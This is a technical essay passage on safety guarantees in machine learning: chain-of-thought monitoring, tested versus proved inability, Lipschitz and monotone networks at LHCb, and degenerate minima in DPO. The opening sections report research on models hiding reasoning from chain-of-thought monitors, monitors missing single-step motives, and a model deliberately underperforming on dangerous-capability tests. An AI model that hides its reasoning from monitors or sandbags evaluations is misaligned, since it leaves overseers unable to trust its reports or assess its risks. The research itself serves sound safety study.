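When a task exceeds what the model can do in one pass, the text has to carry information from each step to the next. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits. The monitor sees the same tokens, but the depth bound doesn't guarantee that the model uses them with the meanings a human reader would assume.

The evidence that they usually do comes from experiments. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, studied tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning. They looked for prompts that would let the models succeed while hiding what they were doing from a monitor, and the models struggled to do both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as evidence that the text is interpretable, but add that transformers can hide a computation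 undetectably in ordinary-looking text. They expect that a model fine-tuned to do this would eventually succeed. Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can also make the text a less reliable record of what the model is doing.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that monitoring can fail without any attempt at concealment. They gave four language models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families hard classification tasks, such as diagnosing a patient, and compared how often a model reached a certain answer with and without a particular attribute, such as the patient's sex, in the prompt. Suppose the correct diagnosis appears in 50 percent of responses with the attribute and 40 percent without it. The attribute then influenced at least a fifth of the correct responses, (50 − 40)/50, so at least a fifth of them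 should mention it if the chains of thought disclose what influenced the answers.

To rule out that the model had already settled on its answer and was only justifying it, they also looked at cases where the model gave that answer with a probability below 1 percent when it had to respond directly. In these cases, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct responses in the diagnosis task, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 percent. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

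Bürger and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier result to what the written reasoning is necessary for. A model making a diagnosis may need to write out the conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. The chain of thought is then necessary for the diagnosis but not for the influence of age. They expect monitoring to work when the property being monitored requires many consecutive passes, as it very likely did in the experiments of Emmons and colleagues.

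The attributes are harmless and the models are fairly small, and a human doctor might not mention the patient's sex either. The finding still limits the assurance, because a monitor has a good chance of catching a plan that the model must work out over many steps, but a much smaller chance of catching a motive that tips a decision in one step. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities could be acting on such a motive.

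### Proved and measured inability

Most current safety arguments from inability rest on tests instead of theorems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its Claude models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that conflict with what their developers intend. The argument's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

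In October, the independent evaluator METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

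A proved limit covers every setting of the weights, so it still holds after retraining, under new prompts, and when a model deliberately underperforms. Testing a model establishes a limit only for that model, with the prompts and tools the testers used. But testers can choose tasks close to the harm they are worried about, whereas no theorem yet connects circuit depth to sabotage.

Guo claims that a transformer's architecture alone sets an accuracy ceiling that no training can raise. Guo reports finding this ceiling at 19 to 31 reasoning steps in twelve architectures, and fine-tuning recovered less than four percentage points. A general limit on written reasoning at that length would be hard to reconcile with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem. A model that writes down the order of the cups after every shuffle has the same easy step to do each time, whether the list has 30 shuffles or 3,000.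 Guo's fine-tuning result is also a measurement, so another training method might succeed, as one did on multiplication.

Measured limits also go out of date as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR could not establish a bound from these tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on trends and on information from Anthropic.

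In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

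Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers report opaque serial depth alongside direct tests of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning. A developer planning to switch to hidden-vector reasoning can calculate the increase in depth before training the model, but can test what the model can do with that depth only after training it.

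## Monotone and Lipschitz-bounded networks: properties that hold for any weights

The limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass are a by-product of its architecture. Designers can also choose an architecture so that every function in its hypothesis class has a property they want, and the trained model then has that property however training turns out. Two such properties are monotonicity, which means that raising a chosen input never lowers the output, and a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes.

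### Making a network monotone

Suppose the slope of a network g in each input always lies between −λ and λ. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, make it monotone by adding λ times the sum of the inputs:

f(x) = g(x) + λ(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ).

The slope of f in each input is the slope of g plus λ, so it lies between 0 and 2λ. For example, if λ = 2 and g falls at a rate of 1.5, f rises at a rate of 0.5. If the output should be monotone in only some inputs, the designer leaves the others out of the sum.

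The construction depends on keeping the slopes of g within the limit λ. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L·d. When one layer feeds into another, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) give every layer the same limit, chosen so that the layers' limits multiply to λ, and scale down any group of weights whose absolute values add up to more than the layer's limit. The rescaled weights stay within that limit wherever gradient descent moves the underlying numbers.

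### Certified radii

A Lipschitz constant also limits how easily a change to the input can change a decision. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when f(x) is positive and "no" when it is negative. If f(x) = 0.6 and L = 2, moving the input by a distance d changes f by at most 2d, so the answer cannot change until the input has moved by at least 0.6/2 = 0.3. In general, the decision at x cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/L, called the certified radius. With more than two classes and ordinary Euclidean distance, the radius is the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2 (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Calculating it takes one run of the network.

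Most networks without attention layers have some Lipschitz constant, but the bound found by multiplying the layers' constants is usually far too large to be useful. If each of ten layers can triple a distance, the product is 59,049, and a score of 0.6 certifies a radius of only about 0.00001. Designers therefore usually limit every layer to a constant of 1. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56's top score on a CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 higher than the next, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to erase that lead. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

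Only some ways of enforcing the limit give a guarantee for any weights. One early method adds a penalty to the loss that pulls each layer toward a Lipschitz constant of 1. Training then meets the limit only approximately, so the guarantee again depends on optimization. Nolte and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the weights inside the network. A third approach starts with weights that satisfy the limit and uses an optimizer whose steps preserve it.

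### Choosing collisions at LHCb

Kitouni and colleagues developed their method for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider that studies particles containing beauty quarks. Protons collide visibly in the detector about 30 million times a second. Software called a trigger selects roughly 100,000 of these collisions per second to store, and the rest are permanently lost.

A beauty particle typically flies about a centimetre before it decays, so one part of the trigger looks for two or three tracks that meet away from the collision point. Undiscovered particles might fly further, and physicists would like to keep those events. But imperfections in the experiment also produce candidates that seem to start far away, and the simulated training data label these as background. In a simplified version of the problem with two inputs, Nolte and colleagues found that an ordinary network learned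 to reject candidates with large displacements. The monotone network accepted them, but it selected a few percent fewer beauty particles overall.

*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the full design. Two networks, one for pairs of tracks and one for triples, each have four hidden layers with 16, 32, 64 and 32 neurons. The pair network has nine inputs and about 4,900 weights. Its output must rise with four of the inputs, three measuring momentum across the beam and one measuring how clearly the tracks miss the collision point. The triple network has 17 inputs and is monotone in seven. Schulte, Delaney and colleagues (*Development of the Topological Trigger for LHCb Run 3*, 2023) tried a range of Lipschitz constants and chose 1.75 for pairs and 2.0 for triples, small enough that ordinary measurement errors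 cannot change the score much. According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), the networks outperform the decision trees LHCb used before.

LHCb has since added Lipschitz-bounded networks with about 500 weights each to identify muons and electrons. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compared them in simulation with otherwise identical networks whose limits were too loose to matter. The two kinds performed identically under normal conditions. When they shifted two muon detectors by 20 millimetres in opposite directions, much further than they expect in practice, the bounded network found 83 percent of muons and the other found 75 percent. A tighter limit would have helped more under such distortions but made the network worse under normal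 conditions, so they did not tighten it.

The constraint did little harm here because physicists had good reason to expect the right answer to be monotone and smooth in these measurements. Image recognition is harder to do with networks constrained this way.

### Accuracy of certified image classifiers

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion weights and achieved the strongest results so far for Lipschitz-bounded networks.

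| Test images | Radius | Correct (%) | Correct and certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

For comparison, the unrestricted ResNet18 that Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas trained with all three of their additions got 95.3 percent on CIFAR-10. It had no extra data, whereas the CIFAR-10 network in the table was also trained on artificially generated images. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights gets roughly 76 percent right, and the best unrestricted models exceed 90 percent. The restriction therefore lowers accuracy by a few percentage points on CIFAR-10 and at least 19 on ImageNet.

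The certified changes are also small. A radius of 36/255 allows an attacker to change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added only about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

Language models pose a further problem because a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope can grow without limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes transformers with components modified to give them a finite constant. One with 145 million weights and a constant below 10 reached 21 percent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 percent for a standard model. To match the standard model, the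 researchers had to let the upper bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The model's true sensitivity may be far lower, but a radius calculated from that bound is too small to be useful.

### When the right answer breaks the constraint

Suppose the forecaster that must give 0.9 in context A and 0.3 in context B receives an input that is 0 in A and 1 in B. A designer who wrongly believes that the event is more likely in B requires the forecast to be monotone in this input, never falling as the input rises. The model's best option is then to answer 0.6 in both contexts, which satisfies the constraint but is wrong in both, with the same approximation error as the one-answer forecaster.

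A Lipschitz limit is less restrictive for a classifier. Dividing f by a constant greater than 1 lowers its Lipschitz constant without changing the sign of any score, so every decision stays the same. But the loss does change, and the function that minimizes it under the limit can misclassify examples that another function in the class gets right. Suppose 90 percent of examples lie at x = 0.1 and have the label "yes", 10 percent lie at x = 0 and have the label "no", and the slope of f can be at most 1. Scores of 0.05 at x = 0.1 and −0.05 at x = 0 classify every example correctly. If the logistic function converts scores to probabilities, their log loss is 0.67 nats. Scores of about 2.2 and 2.1 get every "no" example wrong, yet they have the lowest log loss in the class, about 0.32 nats.

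Multiplying the score by 100 before calculating the loss fixes this example, because the best function in the class then gets every label right. Brau and colleagues describe training losses with this kind of adjustable scale. The slope limit holds at any scale, but the model's accuracy still depends on the loss and on how well training minimizes it.

The distance between images with different correct labels also limits certification, whatever loss is used. If two such images are 0.2 apart, a classifier that gets both right must change its answer somewhere between them, so their certified radii can add up to at most 0.2.

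### Classes that are too small by accident

A constraint can exclude functions that have the desired property. One way to make a ReLU network monotone is to forbid negative weights, since every neuron's output then rises or stays level as the inputs rise. This also makes the network's output convex, because ReLU is convex, and adding convex functions with nonnegative weights or passing the result through another ReLU keeps it convex. The network can therefore compute only functions whose slope never decreases.

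A target that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 until x = 2, is monotone but not convex. A convex function's value at x = 1 is at most the average of its values at 0 and 2. If a convex network were within 0.25 of this target everywhere, its value at x = 1 would be above 0.75, but the average of its values at 0 and 2 would be below (0.25 + 1.25)/2 = 0.75. So the error is at least 0.25 somewhere, however many neurons the network has.

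With several inputs, the class is even smaller. *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) proves that these networks cannot approximate max(x, y), the larger of two numbers, although that function is both monotone and convex. In any function they compute, the slope in one input cannot fall when another input rises. The slope of max(x, y) in x falls from 1 to 0 when y rises above x.

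A theorem states that networks with nonnegative weights can approximate any monotone function. Its proof uses neurons that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, so replacing them with ReLU loses the guarantee (*Overestimation learning with guarantees*, 2021). *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) restores the guarantee for ReLU by forbidding positive weights instead. Each layer then reverses the direction of change, so an even number of layers preserves it. Four such layers can approximate any monotone function, although the constraint makes training more sensitive to the starting weights.

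Nolte and colleagues had to avoid a similar problem. Under their limits on the weights, a ReLU network cannot compute |x| with a slope of 1. It can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), but adding them would take a weight of 1 on each, and the absolute values of the weights can sum to at most 1. Nolte and colleagues therefore replace the ReLUs with neurons that sort their inputs. Sorting x and −x puts |x| first, and the next layer can pass it on with a single weight of 1.

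### Rounding errors

The guarantee for any weights is proved for exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that somebody who controls a network's weights can exploit the rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. The certifier was formally verified and calculated exactly, but its proof assumed that the network also used exact arithmetic, when in fact the network rounded at every layer. Murray fixes this by calculating a separate bound on the rounding error and allowing for it in the certificate.

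Software mistakes can also make a certificate wrong. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which a published certifier approved 98.42 percent of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though researchers found changes within that distance that fooled the model.

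### Properties that have no formula

A certified radius guarantees that a model's answer won't change within that radius, so a confidently wrong answer stays wrong throughout. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer while the model is in use, and that no current method comes close to this. Designers can guarantee monotonicity and Lipschitz bounds because these properties can be written as conditions on a model's inputs and outputs.

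Even a precisely defined property can fall outside this method. Physicists at LHCb want the trigger's chance of selecting a beauty particle not to fall as the particle's lifetime increases. Lifetime is not an input to the network, so constraints on the network's inputs cannot guarantee this. In *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) found that the trigger for three tracks lost about 2.2 percentage points of efficiency for each picosecond of lifetime beyond four. Adding a loss term that penalizes dependence on lifetime reduced the drop to about 0.7 points (± 0.55) per picosecond. For this property, LHCb has to rely on the training objective and on how well training minimizes it.

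A simulation can record lifetime as a number, but nobody has written "honest" or "harmless" as a condition on a model's inputs and outputs. Honesty depends partly on what the model represents as true, and harm can depend on who reads a statement and what they do next. A designer could build a language model that cannot output any word on a list, but the model could still deceive people with the remaining words.

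## Direct preference optimization: a loss with unwanted global minima

Because nobody can write "helpful" or "harmless" as a formula, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on these choices. The developers of Llama 3 and OLMo adopted it, as Fisch, Zayats and colleagues note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO as a simpler replacement for training with a separate reward model and showed that the two methods share an optimum. This argument for DPO depends on the global minimum of its loss, and researchers have since worked out which other models also minimize that loss.

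### From rewards to a loss

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. It first fits a reward model, which gives each answer y a number r(y). Under the Bradley–Terry model of choice, people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

and the reward model minimizes log loss on the recorded choices. The second stage trains the language model π to maximize

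(average reward of its answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers y that π gives, so it grows as π moves away from the reference. A larger β penalizes that movement more heavily.

Rafailov and colleagues get from there to DPO in three steps, shown here for a single prompt.

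1. The best possible model in the second stage is π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
3. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so Z cancels, and the language model can take the place of the reward model in the log loss.

For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the result is

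L = −ln σ( β ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)] ).

Suppose people prefer w to l 75 percent of the time. The difference in reward is then ln 3. The optimal model multiplies the reference odds of w over l by 3 when β = 1, and by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, when β = 0.1.

The first step assumes that the policy class, meaning the hypothesis class of the language model, contains every probability distribution over answers. The shared optimum must also be unique, which requires data that cover all the answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows in a lemma that the DPO loss has many minimizers without such coverage. If we take one minimizer, scale its probabilities for all the answers in the data by a common factor, and distribute the remaining probability among the other answers in any way, the result is still a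 minimizer.

### Minima on answers that nobody compared

Fisch and colleagues consider a finite dataset in which no answer appears in more than one comparison, and a model with a separate parameter for each answer. The loss then approaches its lowest value, zero, only as the probability of every rejected answer goes to zero. The preferred answers need only keep a nonzero probability. The global optima therefore include models that put nearly all their probability on answers that never appeared in training, and almost none on the preferred answers.

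Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability. One model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 and the rejected answer 0.05. The odds are 18 to 1, and the loss is −ln σ(0.1 · ln 18), or about 0.56. Another model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.001, the rejected answer one in a billion, and the rest to an answer that nobody has seen. Its odds are a million to 1, and its loss is about 0.22. The second model has the lower loss, although it almost never gives the preferred answer.

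Changing β does not help, because the model with the higher odds has the lower loss for every positive β. Fisch and colleagues say that β can slow the approach to a degenerate solution but cannot change where training ends.

Two defects in the data contribute to this result. The first is that each pair has only one label, so the preferred answer wins every recorded comparison and the loss keeps falling as the odds grow, as it did for the forecaster that saw an event happen ten times out of ten. Collecting many labels for the same pair fixes this. If 75 percent of them favour w, the loss is lowest at odds of 59,049 to 1. The second defect is that labels for the same two answers, however many there are, cannot determine how much probability the two should have in total. Probabilities of 0.59049 and 0.00001 give odds of 59,049 to 1, and so do 0.00059049 and 0.00000001.

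Every language model puts nearly all its probability on texts that are not in the preference data, because any particular long text is very unlikely. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, the preferred answers in a set of 100 comparisons have an average log-probability of about −247 after the first pass through the data. Putting most of the probability on unseen texts is a fault only if those texts are bad answers, but the DPO loss does not depend on how the probability is divided among them.

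RLHF has some protection here, because its KL penalty covers every answer the model might give. If the reference model gives a string of gibberish a probability of e^(−300), a model that always answers with that string incurs a penalty of 300β, which is 30 units of reward at β = 0.1. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss can also be derived from a version of the problem in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. In that version, if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the optimal model gives every answer in the dataset, including the preferred ones, at most 1/e (about 37 percent) of its reference probability.

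### A policy class that is too small

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, examine the assumption that the model can represent any distribution. They suppose that data is unlimited and minimization is perfect, so any failure they find cannot be due to scarce labels or a weak optimizer.

The model's implicit reward is β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A model with a limited number of weights can produce only some implicit reward functions. If the true reward is one of them, DPO finds it. If not, Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO finds the closest one, measured by the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result then depends on which comparisons the dataset contains.

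The example has three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single weight θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Raising θ correctly favours the first answer over the third, but it also makes the second answer, which is the best, less likely.

Suppose β = 1, 98 percent of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, and each of the other two pairs accounts for 1 percent. The loss is lowest at θ ≈ 0.91, where the three answers have probabilities of about 0.64, 0.10 and 0.26. The second answer, which is the best, has become the least likely, and the average reward has dropped from 1 to about 0.85. Coverage is complete, since every pair appears in the data and the reference gives each answer a probability of one third.

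A smaller imbalance is enough. If the other two pairs are compared equally often, DPO ranks the first answer above the second whenever the first and third are compared more than about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs. This threshold is the same for every β. When all three pairs are compared equally often, DPO moves θ in the right direction. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ whatever the counts, because its second stage maximizes the reward of the answers the model gives.

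In their theoretical results, Fisch and colleagues assume a model flexible enough to fit every comparison, while Gopalan and colleagues assume one too rigid to match the true reward. A large language model can be both, since it has far more weights than there are comparisons in a typical dataset but far fewer than there are possible texts. It is harder to tell how much the rigidity matters in practice, because Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis is accurate only for large β, when the model stays close to the reference, whereas *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.1 as a common setting.

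### Where gradient descent goes

Training does not necessarily reach the bad minima. In the following simple model, gradient descent moves toward the good one. The model has a separate score for each of three answers and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. Starting from equal scores, each step of gradient descent on one comparison raises the preferred answer's score, lowers the rejected answer's by the same amount, and leaves the unseen third answer's unchanged. Once the scores are 3, −3 and 0, the preferred answer has a probability of 0.95 and the unseen answer 0.05.

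Real language models use the same weights for many answers, which can change the outcome. Fisch and colleagues study a model that chooses each word independently, using the same set of word scores. Suppose its vocabulary has three words, its answers are always two words long, and it is trained on one comparison, in which people preferred "yes please" to "no please". "Please" appears in both answers, so its score does not change. Training raises the score of "yes" and lowers that of "no" by the same amount g. With β = 0.1, the probabilities and the loss change as follows.

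| g | "yes please" (preferred) | "no please" (rejected) | "yes yes" (unseen) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.163 | 0.022 | 0.443 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 0.903 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 0.987 | 0.31 |

Training makes the preferred answer more likely at first. Once the probability of "yes" exceeds that of "no" by more than 50 percentage points in each position, further training makes the preferred answer less likely and moves its probability to "yes yes". Fisch and colleagues prove that, in this kind of model, probability moves toward answers made up entirely of the word that most distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one.

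A transformer can treat the two positions differently, so it need not fail in this way. But Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, saw a similar rise and fall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. They trace it to the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. If a is the gradient for the preferred answer and b the gradient for the rejected one, a small step changes the preferred answer's probability in proportion to

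‖a‖² − a·b.

This is negative when b is longer than a and points in a similar direction. Lowering the rejected answer's probability then lowers the preferred answer's probability by more than the direct push raises it.

Kim and colleagues compared a single training step on one pair of answers with a step on many pairs at once. The step on one pair made the preferred answer and an answer similar in meaning to it more likely, and made the rejected answer less likely. The step on many pairs made many of the preferred answers less likely. The researchers attribute part of this drop to similarities in meaning between answers to different prompts.

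### Measured falls in probability

When preferred answers become less probable during such training, researchers call it likelihood displacement. The table gives average changes in log-probability under DPO. The GPT-2 figures come from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, and the others come from *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026). All four runs used comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

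| Model | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, 100 comparisons, 1,000 passes | −61.1 | −178.0 |
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 |

A change of −11.90 means a typical preferred answer became about 150,000 times less likely. In the same Pythia run, the log-probability of unrelated answers fell by 27.55 on average, while that of the outputs the model already considered most likely rose by 5.85. For LLaMA-7B, the log-probability of preferred answers hardly changed, and on a second dataset, UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Qwen1.5-7B is about as large as LLaMA-7B.

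The GPT-2 run is an extreme case, since hardly anyone would make 1,000 passes over 100 comparisons. Cho and colleagues also trained for unusually long, making 100 passes over 1 percent of UltraFeedback with a half-billion-weight Qwen model. The log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fell, and so did each pair's total probability. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected answers also became much less likely on a held-out test set.

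The preferred answers lost probability in these measurements, but that doesn't establish that the models got worse. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing. It calls the displacement catastrophic if those answers are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite. Its experiments produced catastrophic cases even when models were trained on a single prompt with one-token answers.

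Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 responses. They then trained it to prefer five correct responses to five incorrect ones, leaving the model's most likely response out of both groups. Training made the correct responses more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted response more likely. DPO can therefore reinforce a mistake without training on it if the reference model's most likely answer is wrong.

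### Repairs that change the loss

A developer can try to keep the argument from global minima by choosing a loss without the unwanted ones. In reward model distillation, Fisch and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model, then use a squared error to train the language model so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in the reward model's scores. Those scores are finite, so the odds that minimize the loss are finite too. This restores part of the first premise, that the property holds at every global minimum. Their proof that the minimizer is also optimal for RLHF assumes that the training distribution includes every possible pair of answers. If some answers are missing, scaling down the probabilities of all the answers in the data by the same factor leaves the squared error unchanged, so distillation determines the odds between two answers in the data but not the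 total probability of those answers.

Adding a penalty γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π) can fix the total probability of the compared answers. This divergence has its arguments in the opposite order from the one in RLHF, and it becomes large when the model gives very little probability to an answer that the reference considers likely. A simple example has three answers that are equally likely under the reference, one comparison between two of them, and a separate parameter for each answer. Setting the derivatives of the penalized DPO loss to zero shows that the answer left out of the comparison keeps its reference probability of one third, and that probability moves only from the rejected answer to the preferred one. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the preferred answer ends at about 0.67 and the rejected one near zero. But in Fisch and colleagues' experiments, adding this penalty to DPO brought no benefit over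 the distillation methods, which suggests that much of the practical gain came from the reward model.

They tested the methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using training sets in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 percent of the comparisons. They judged the results with a reward model trained on human choices, which tended to favour longer summaries. When the longer summary won at most half of the training comparisons, every distillation method did better than DPO. The best was generally a pessimistic ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different preference for length. On each batch, this method distils from whichever reward model best matches the language model, and it adds the KL penalty. The training comparisons did not resemble the choices used to judge the model, so the ensemble also makes training less dependent on the fifth premise. Without this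 artificial bias in the comparisons, the gain was small. The ensemble's answers won 65.8 percent of the time against the starting model's, and DPO's won 64.2 percent.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, build an ensemble without reward models. They split the comparisons into separate parts, train a DPO-style model on each, and score every answer by the lowest probability any model gives it, after adjusting the models to a common scale. An unseen answer that only one model favours therefore gets a low score. Their theorem guarantees that, with enough data, the ensemble does almost as well as any rival model whose answers the data cover well. DPO's corresponding guarantee requires the data to cover every model in the class. The ensemble's guarantee restores the first premise where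 the data are good enough, but the proof is for a finite table of prompts and answers with no shared weights. If shared weights led every model in the ensemble to favour "yes yes", that answer could still get a high score.

Cho and colleagues replace the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. The mixture can't fall to zero, so making the rejected answer less likely can lower the loss only by a limited amount. With an equal mixture and three equally likely answers in the reference, the model that gives the preferred and rejected answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 has a loss of about 0.62. The model that gives them 0.001 and one in a billion has a loss of about 0.98, so the better model now has the lower loss. For a single comparison, they prove that the minimum gives the preferred answer a probability of 1. This removes the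 unwanted minima, but the model then always gives the same answer to the prompt and no longer stays near the reference, as it is meant to in RLHF.

Pipano and colleagues derive the loss from a different penalty, which raises the 37 percent limit on answers in the dataset to 100 percent. This removes one theoretical reason for the preferred answers to lose probability, but doesn't guarantee that they gain any.

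A limited policy class needs a different fix. Gopalan and colleagues add an auxiliary variable for every answer in the training data, which adjusts the answer's implicit reward during training. A penalty restricts these variables to adjustments that would not change the optimal RLHF model, at least close to the reference. In the three-answer example, the first two answers must therefore receive the same adjustment. If that adjustment is 1.5 and the third answer gets none, the model has to supply −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which it can do with a negative θ. The combined rewards are then 1, 2 and 0, so the second answer ranks highest. The variables restore the third premise, that the intended function is in the class, by enlarging the class during training.

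They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions in subjects from law to chemistry. Accuracy was 25.4 percent before training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent with the auxiliary variables. This large gain doesn't prove that misspecification was holding DPO back, because the auxiliary variables also let training fit a difficult comparison while changing the language model less.

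### Repairs that steer or stop training

Other methods leave the bad minima in place and try to keep training away from them. Mouiche and Bahi reduce the influence of a rejected answer once it is very unlikely. With this change, the preferred answers in the Pythia run gained between 1.17 and 1.30 in log-probability, whereas they had lost 11.90 under DPO. The reduction depends on the model's current probabilities, but the gradient calculation treats it as a constant. The result is therefore not the gradient of a fixed loss, so there is no obvious loss to which a theorem about global minima would apply.

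A common and simple safeguard adds an ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that, in a version of DPO with such a term, the implicit reward of the preferred answers stayed between −0.072 and +0.052 while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2. Cho and colleagues warn that the added term can dominate training, because the DPO gradient shrinks as the odds grow and the supervised gradient does not.

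Many real runs avoid the worst outcomes without any repair because they start from a capable model and end after a few passes through the data. DPO starts at the reference model, where the loss is ln 2 (about 0.69), and the model has to change a lot before the preferred answers lose most of their probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat RLHF at summarization and single-turn dialogue with models of up to six billion weights. A better starting model doesn't always help, though. When Mouiche and Bahi gave Pythia extra supervised training before DPO, the log-probability of its preferred answers still fell by 12.20.

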